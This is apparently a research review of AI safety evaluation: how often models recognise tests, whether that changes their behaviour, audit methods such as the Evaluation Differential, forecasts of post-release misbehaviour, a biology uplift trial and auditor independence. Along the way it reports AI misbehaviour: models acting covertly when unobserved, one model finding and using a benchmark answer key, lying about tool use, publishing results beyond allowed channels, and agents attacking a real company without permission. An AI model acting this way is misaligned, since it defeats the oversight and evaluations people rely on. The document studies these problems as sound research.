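Needham and colleagues (2025, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*) asked nine frontier models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

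Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user had a genuine need or wanted to see how the model would respond. They then scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

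Li and colleagues also found two sources of bias in earlier measurements. First, researchers often use real conversations with several AI models, and every model tested rated those with Claude as most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote the answers accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when ideally it would account for none. Second, questions that work well for one model can work poorly for another. Using the same questions for every model lowered some AUROC results by up to 0.08, while the range across the 12 models was only 0.13.

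These figures show how well models recognise tests when asked to. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but that assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has established. More importantly, recognising a test would distort the results only if it made the model behave differently than it does in real use.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

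Comparing a model's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in tests it does not is a poor way to find out whether recognition affects behaviour. If a model lies less often in the tests it recognises, recognition might be the cause, but the scenarios that are easiest to recognise may also be those with the most obvious ethical choice. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same.

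In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, altered a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and less often when they introduced it. This is evidence that recognising a test changes the behaviour being measured, although Needham and colleagues' results are compatible with recognition having no effect.

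The finding makes another result from the same study harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained models to stop scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals their developers do not share. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests, so the reduction might be smaller in real use. The experiment cannot show how much smaller, because a test with awareness suppressed still differs from real use in many other ways.

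Any such experiment also depends on changing only the model's awareness of being tested. Some researchers use steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. They find a pattern associated with being tested, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model becomes safer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that this pattern can overlap with the one for refusal. Strengthening it could then make the model refuse more often even if awareness had no effect on its decision. This objection is specific to steering, although suppressing part of a model's written reasoning might also have side effects.

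Recognising a test may make a model look safer or less safe, so a tester who knows only that a model suspected a test cannot assume that the result is too favourable. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse if it concludes that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined what models think a test is for, using 55 safety questions that often led Qwen3-32B to mention being tested. It distinguishes between a model thinking that the user is testing its abilities and thinking that the user is checking whether it will refuse. The model was more likely to comply with a request when it thought the test concerned its abilities.

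In March 2026, Anthropic published a case in which recognising a test probably raised a model's ability score. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. It noticed that the questions were unusually specific and had many conditions, guessed which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it. This took real research skill, but the same method wouldn't work on users' ordinary questions, which have no answer key.

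### What developers reported in 2026

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model indicated it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Training can change such rates considerably. Li and colleagues cite the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

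Figures of this kind are a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic separately looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, and found them in about 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The difference suggests that the method was detecting something related to testing, but Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved differently when the signs were present.

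*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was aligned, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Declining was more informative than a report of no problems would have been, but it left the developer without the outside judgement it had asked for.

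The reported rates are hard to compare across companies because each depends on the tests, whether the model writes out its reasoning, and which remarks the developer counts as awareness. A developer could also lower its rate, and make its system card look better, by training a model not to mention tests that it still recognizes.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use. Li and colleagues' method can show which tests need the most revision. On a group of common benchmarks, three of the frontier models gave answers indicating a test more than 83% of the time on average. A developer could run the same check before relying on a safety result, then revise or replace the tests that models recognise most easily.

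Models may recognise a test even when its tasks are realistic. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark based on work that people do in their jobs, and from a small set of programming problems. When they asked about the motive behind the interactions, at most 5% of the model's answers were that someone was measuring its performance. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it chose a test more than 89% of the time.

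Tests of dangerous behaviour are especially hard to disguise. To find out whether an agent would delete a company's data, a tester has to build an imitation company, and the agent may notice that the company's files are too tidy or that it has too few staff. Building tests from real usage data can remove some of these clues. Because newer models recognise tests better than older ones, a test that works today may need replacing before the next release.

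A tester can instead try to persuade the model that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add a marker to its output when it sees signs of testing. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a deployed model.

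The result shows that small changes in framing can have a large effect, but researchers built this model to respond to such cues. A more capable model might discount the message, or treat it as something a real user would be unlikely to send. If developers used the same message in every test, the message itself would become a sign of testing.

### Reading and altering internal activity

Testers who can see inside a model do not have to rely on its answers to tell whether it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of six models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the best probe could distinguish real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7, even though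 an AI judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

The probe readings did not predict which answers would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for all six models, and for four of them it was no better than with a probe that looked for a random pattern. A high reading may reveal awareness that the model does not express, but it may also reflect another difference between benchmark questions and ordinary conversation, such as style. An auditor could not safely discard individual answers based on such a probe.

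Altering the internal activity is more ambitious, because it aims to make the model behave as if nobody were testing it. Li and colleagues list several studies in which steering models towards or away from awareness of being tested changed behaviour relevant to safety. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, steering towards awareness raised a model's score for mentioning tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. Steering away from it had little visible effect, since the models hardly mentioned tests to begin with.

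Strong steering can damage a model's performance, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty answers. A model that cannot complete its task may appear to have stopped misbehaving. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, steering worked less well than a sentence in the prompt. Because of the overlap with refusal, a steered model that complies more often may have lost some of its tendency to refuse rather than its belief that it is in a test. The tester would then overestimate the danger in real use.

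Outside auditors also need the developer's cooperation to use any of these techniques on a model whose internal workings are private. If they get access and find that several kinds of steering make the model much less safe, while random changes of the same strength do not, they would have reason to trust its ordinary test result less.

### Limiting the conclusion

Vishwarupe and colleagues take a different approach and ask which conclusions a test can still support if a model behaves differently in tests. They define the Evaluation Differential as the difference between a behaviour's rate or average score in two settings:

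ED = P(test) − P(use)

Evaluators measure P(test) by running a set of tasks in settings that look like tests, and P(use) by running the same tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use. They must use the same scoring rule in both, or a difference between the two could come from the judge rather than the model. Each behaviour has its own differential. For example, a model might lie equally often in both settings but refuse more often in tests.

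To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide the differential by how much the scores normally vary:

nED = ED / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average of the two settings' variances, and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and 25% of runs that resemble real use, so the differential is −20 percentage points. If each run counts as either scheming or not, σ is about 0.34 and the normalised value is about −0.58, a medium effect by statistical convention.

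An average across tests and real use cannot show whether a model behaves differently in the two settings. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test and never in real use, while another behaves safely half the time in both. If a tester combines equal numbers of runs from each setting, both models score 50%, and adding more runs in the same proportion will not distinguish them. The tester has to report the results for each setting separately.

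How much a differential weakens a conclusion depends on what the conclusion says.

| Claim | What the test can still support |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | The claim stands for the conditions in which the tester saw it happen |
| The model does this no more often in real use than in the test | The claim stands if there is good evidence that the test brings out the behaviour at least as often as real use does |
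| The model does this in 5% of real uses | The test supports only a rough range, or a limit in one direction if the direction of the differential is known |
| The model does this in less than 10% of real uses | The tester must withdraw the claim if the differential would put the real rate above 10% |
| Any claim about real use when nobody can estimate the differential | The claim remains undetermined until someone finds better evidence |

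In the scheming example, the 5% rate appears to meet a limit of 10%, but the estimated rate in real use is 25%. A much smaller difference can matter when a result is close to the limit. The hypothetical model that refused 96% of harmful requests had to refuse at least 95% to pass, so it would fall below the pass mark if it refused two percentage points less often in real use.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose an audit procedure called TRACE. The auditor first writes down the exact claim, including any limit it depends on, then creates the two kinds of setting and checks whether independent people can tell them apart. Next, the auditor runs the same tasks in both and removes suspected clues one at a time to see which affect the behaviour. Finally, the auditor publishes the original claim next to the version the evidence supports.

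This approach does not require establishing what a model knows or believes. It also covers differences that do not depend on the model recognising a test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. A sycophancy test containing only questions could therefore mislead even if the model did not recognise it as a test.

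So far the support for TRACE comes mostly from reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to published accounts of earlier cases and made no new measurements. For the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, they conclude that anti-scheming training reduced covert behaviour under the reported test conditions, but that the results do not establish a lasting reduction in real use. For Anthropic's destructive-coding test, they would withhold any claim about real use until someone measures behaviour in both settings.

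The main difficulty is that the imitation of ordinary use is also a test. If a model recognises this, it may behave well in both settings, and the measured differential will be close to zero even if the true one is large. A small differential is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. Some tests, such as an elaborate scenario written for a red team, have no ordinary equivalent, and for those the claim would remain undetermined.

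Developers could also train a model to behave consistently in the particular settings that auditors use. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest keeping some settings secret and changing them over time, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. They also worry that a developer who alone chooses which settings represent ordinary use could pick those in which its model does best. They want independent auditors to be able to challenge that choice, and the developer to disclose how much of the original test it repeated.

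## Whether test results predict what happens after release

Predictive validity is the degree to which test results predict behaviour or harm outside the test. A test could give the same score every time and catch every planted flaw, yet predict poorly how a model behaves once millions of people are using it. Even a test that realistically imitates ordinary use could have this problem, so researchers eventually have to compare test results with what a model does after release.

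### What a proper study would need

In an ideal study, testers write down a forecast before release, observe how the model behaves in use, and compare the two. The forecast has to be a claim that real use can prove wrong, such as "the model will help with a harmful request in 4 of every 100,000 conversations," rather than a test result such as a 96% refusal rate. Testers record it in advance because people who already know the outcome can easily find an old test result that seems to have predicted it.

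The comparison requires three kinds of data. A random sample of real conversations shows how often the model misbehaves. Incident reports cover harm that never appears in a conversation, such as money that a victim loses to a fraudulent email. A count of uses turns incidents into a rate, since 50 incidents in a million uses are far more worrying than 50 in a billion. Even then, the number of reports depends on how often people report harm:

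reported incidents = uses × rate of harm per use × share of harms reported

If reports double while use stays the same, the model may have become more harmful, or people may have become more likely to report harm.

A sample of real conversations could help explain why a forecast was wrong. In the hypothetical refusal test, the model failed to refuse 4% of harmful requests. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, the forecast is 4 failures per 100,000 conversations. Suppose reviewers read 500,000 real conversations and find 60 failures, or 12 per 100,000, which is three times the forecast. If 1,500 of those conversations contained a harmful request, the model failed on 4% of them, as in the test, and the forecast was wrong because users made harmful requests three times as often as assumed. If only 500 did, the model failed on 12% of them, and the test underestimated its failure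 rate.

Companies already collect large amounts of usage data, but often for purposes other than assessing safety. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, response times and customer retention can show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not, for example, whether it helps users check its answers. Such data therefore cannot confirm a safety claim based on a benchmark.

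### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Benchmarks often seem to overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem. But the researchers could measure the errors, so a better choice of tests might have revealed them before release.

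In another study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 28 documented cases from education, healthcare and software engineering. One recurring mistake was treating good short-term results, or results that people achieved with AI help, as evidence of lasting ability. These cases can show that benchmark scores and real results diverge, but not how often, because they are not a random sample of all uses of AI.

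### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has published a study that comes close to the ideal. Three of its researchers described "production evaluations" in a blog post in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further and compared forecasts with outcomes.

Researchers start with a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, after removing information that identifies the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counts the known kinds. The share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

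With this approach, researchers don't have to guess what users will ask, and the model has few signs that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use. They compared all 20 forecasts with a simple baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For prohibited content, they also compared their forecasts with OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

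| Comparison | Result for deployment simulation | Result for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of 13 large changes in prohibited content | Right for 12 (92%) | Older tests right for 7 (54%) |
| Rates of prohibited content from GPT-5.4 | Closer for 6 of 9 kinds | Older tests closer for 3 |
| All tracked rates for GPT-5.4 | Closer for 11 of 20 kinds | Previous model's rate closer for 9 |
| GPT-5.4 rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | Closer for 8 of 11 kinds | Previous model's rate closer for 3 |

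For example, answers that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a fall, but the failure rate on the older tests rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

The 92% and 54% figures are based on only 13 changes. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content. Those tests were so easy that no model failed any of them, so they could not show whether a new model was better or worse. In real use, the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

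Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. The simulation did better when behaviour changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change.

To measure how far a forecast missed, Williams and colleagues used this formula:

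error = the larger of (forecast rate / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast rate)

An error of 2 means that the forecast was either twice or half the actual rate. Most errors were below 5, but the worst was 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software accurately enough. Without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5.

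The study was also only partly a forecast. The researchers registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation and revised the predictions on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The original predictions were not clearly more accurate than either the older tests or the assumption of no change. The revised ones did better against the older tests, but the researchers later found and corrected errors in their comparison figures, so they do not treat that result as confirmed.

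Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can also hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader overlooks a subtle kind of deception in both sets of conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are wrong. The study also measures what the model wrote, not whether anyone was harmed.

Because outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent auditor could use this method to roughly compare models from different companies. However, WildChat may suit OpenAI's models best because its conversations came from ChatGPT users.

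Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased agent do this on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, so the researchers had another AI model imitate those systems' responses. When that model had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, an AI judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 49.5% of the time, almost as often as if it were guessing. Without these materials, it did so 11.6% of the time. Realistic simulation should make forecasts for agents more accurate, but a convincing transcript doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

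### A laboratory trial and the benchmarks before it

Observing a released model can show how often it gives people dangerous help, but not what they would have achieved without it. Researchers can estimate how much difference the model makes by running a controlled trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

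Benchmark results had suggested that the models might help considerably. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the trial's results. On average, they expected 27% of the group with AI models and 12% of the internet-only group to complete the three core tasks.

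Four people in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed them. The 95% confidence interval for the group with models runs from about 1% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was too high.

The trial leaves open whether the models helped. It had so few successes that the data are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the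 nonprofit that ran the trial, interprets the main result as some evidence against a large effect.

At about the same time, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. It found a much larger benefit from using the models.

| What researchers measured | Result |
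|---|---|
| A model alone answering virology questions | o3 outperformed 94% of experts |
| Novices solving biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone |
| Novices completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% with the internet alone |

The tasks and participants differed, so the move from computer to laboratory may not fully explain the contrast. But Hong and colleagues' records suggest several reasons why a benchmark could overstate how much a model helps a novice. Experts wrote the benchmark questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Some techniques are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often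 outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

A trial still differs from real use. Hong and colleagues made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by not requiring participants to combine the steps into one project. But participants could not ask experts for help, which made success harder.

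The models in the trial are now more than a year old. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software, and that one model wrote and ran a successful DNA-assembly procedure on a laboratory robot. Robots could do some of the manual work that held back the novices. The 2025 trial therefore cannot set an upper limit on how much current models could help.

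Trials are slow and expensive, so developers may run smaller ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam model with Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan, which nobody tested in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, although the study had few participants and one extreme result. A small study that finds no clear difference cannot rule out a large effect. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

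### Three cases from 2026

Real incidents can also show what tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When staff began using the model, it behaved in several unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, it published its results on a public website although it had been told to share them only on the company's Slack. OpenAI paused access to the model. The tests predicted this model's behaviour poorly, at least partly because they did not reflect tasks that last for hours or days. OpenAI did not publish how often the failures occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how far the tests had underestimated them.

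In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A study that counted only incidents among customers would miss this attack because it happened during a test. The attack shows what the agents would do under those conditions, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. An earlier test of hacking skills could have shown that agents were able to attack a real company, but not whether they would do so without permission. To judge whether OpenAI's tests predicted the attack, researchers would need a forecast from before July of how likely the agents were to attack without permission.

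In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. The tests clearly influenced the decision. But because OpenAI withheld the model, nobody can tell whether the decision prevented serious harm or the tests raised a false alarm.

### Why correct predictions are hard to observe

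The same difficulty affects any test that developers act on. Suppose developers test ten models, withhold the five that fail, and release the other five, which cause no harm. This would happen if the test were perfect, but also if none of the ten models were dangerous and the test had failed five of them for no good reason. Universities have a similar problem with entrance exams, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have done.

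Developers may also fix a model that fails a test. If the test predicts that the model will often help with fraud, and the developer then retrains it, a low rate of fraud after release does not prove the prediction wrong. A fair comparison needs a new prediction for the released version with its safeguards in place.

The most serious harms are rare, so even a large study may not contain one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They designed their audit of GPT-5.4 to find new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of about 700,000 sampled answers. Misbehaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 3,000 times a day in a service that produced 100 million answers daily. The limit also depends on the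 audit noticing any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and nobody has confirmed that it would.

Many harms never reach a public record. A fraud victim may not know that a criminal used AI, and a company may keep an incident private. Bengio and colleagues report that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices reduce risk. Several governments have begun to require or encourage reports, but it is too early to tell how useful those systems will be.

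Models also change quickly. The four models in Williams and colleagues' study came out within about eight months, leaving little time to observe delayed harms from one before the next arrived. What users ask for changes too. The study found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Someone who simply compares the months before and after a release could therefore mistake a change in users' requests for a change in the model.

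### Study designs that help

A developer can reduce some of these problems by releasing a model in stages. The developer gives the model to a small group, compares the observed failures with a forecast, and expands access only if the two are close enough. The early stages can reveal common failures but not rare ones. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 independent uses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%. The first users may also be unusual. OpenAI's staff, for example, probably give a model different tasks than the general public does.

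Choosing the early users at random would make a staged release more informative. If half of a group receives the new model and half keeps the old one during the same weeks, changes in the news or the school calendar will affect both halves. The developer can then be more confident that a difference in misbehaviour comes from the model. Random assignment would be hard to justify for a model that might cause severe harm, so it is better suited to studying milder misbehaviour.

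Researchers can also run a test on an old model with a known problem to see whether the test would have detected it before release. Williams and colleagues did this with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, and found that their automated audit would have caught it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and already known to the researchers. As with re-audits for known flaws, a stronger study would need many old models, including some without known incidents, and testers who did not know which were which.

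OpenAI used a related method before it restored access to its long-running model. It recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and added a new monitor that could pause the work. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. The company also reports that improving the model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Predictive validity requires this kind of link between tests and outcomes, but OpenAI did not publish the figures. Tests built from past incidents may also not predict new kinds of failure.

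When a developer withholds a model, simulation can provide some of the missing evidence about how it would have behaved after release. The developer could have the model answer recorded conversations, without sending the answers to users, and count how often it shows the behaviour that led to the decision to withhold it. This could show whether the behaviour appears outside the original test, but not what harm a release would have caused.

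Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts in system cards and later report how accurate they were. If a developer forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of ten releases, readers would have 200 forecasts to check. One fault in the simulation could affect every forecast for a release, so the results would not be independent, but they would still show whether the developer tends to underestimate problems, and by how much.

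## What makes an outside audit trustworthy

An audit that uses the best methods described so far could still be unreliable. The company might hide its riskiest model, the auditor might soften a finding to keep a client, or the audit team might have nobody who understands biological weapons. How much an audit can show depends on the auditor's access, independence and competence, and on how much of the company the audit covers.

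### Four limits on what an audit can show

An auditor with black-box access can only send requests to a model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal values and workings, and grey-box access lies in between. In the hypothetical refusal test, an auditor with black-box access could count the 480 refusals, but could not tell whether customers use the same version of the model or whether a separate filter stopped some of the requests. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors also need internal records and staff interviews to check claims about how the company makes decisions. In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

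An auditor can't easily be independent of a company that controls its access to models. Developers choose their assessors and negotiate confidential contracts with them, so even an unpaid non-profit may worry about losing access to the next model if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that people wait before moving between auditor and developer, and that payment never depend on the result. Other professions consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Frontier auditors would struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with five equal clients and no other work would get 20% of its fees from each.

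Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, since one audit may need experts in biology, hacking, model internals and corporate governance. The shortage makes independence harder, because many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. As a compromise, developers' recent employees could do narrow technical work for an audit that someone else leads.

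Even a correct finding can mislead readers if the audit's scope is too narrow, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor can make this mistake by overlooking internal models, poorly protected servers, or dangers that arise only when the company combines components that are safe alone. It can also happen when the company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the result no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine how the company uses its computing hardware, which could reveal an unannounced training run or internal system.

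### Four levels of assurance

Few audits will have complete access or cover everything, so readers need to know how much confidence each one justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion it permits | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, control over its safety filters, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to reveal; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
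| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
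| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company is obeying agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they cannot see, so they may catch an honest mistake but probably not a lie. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests, look for sandbagging, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they watch major decisions as the company makes them, any certificate expires when something important changes, and someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat.

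Miles Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, although some of the co-authors work at METR. Brundage also founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

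The levels rank audits by access and effort, but nobody has measured how accurate audits at each level are. Brundage and colleagues write that an AAL-3 conclusion is highly likely to be true, but this is their judgement of what such thorough work should achieve. An auditor with complete access and a poor method could still miss a flaw. Blind trials on models with deliberately planted flaws could show how much the detection rate improves from one level to the next.

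### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants had had to submit an annual audit by a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

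The system had safeguards similar to many proposed for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

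The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the auditor's measurements. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not when or where they would happen.
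4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors in each group reported with what the engineers measured.

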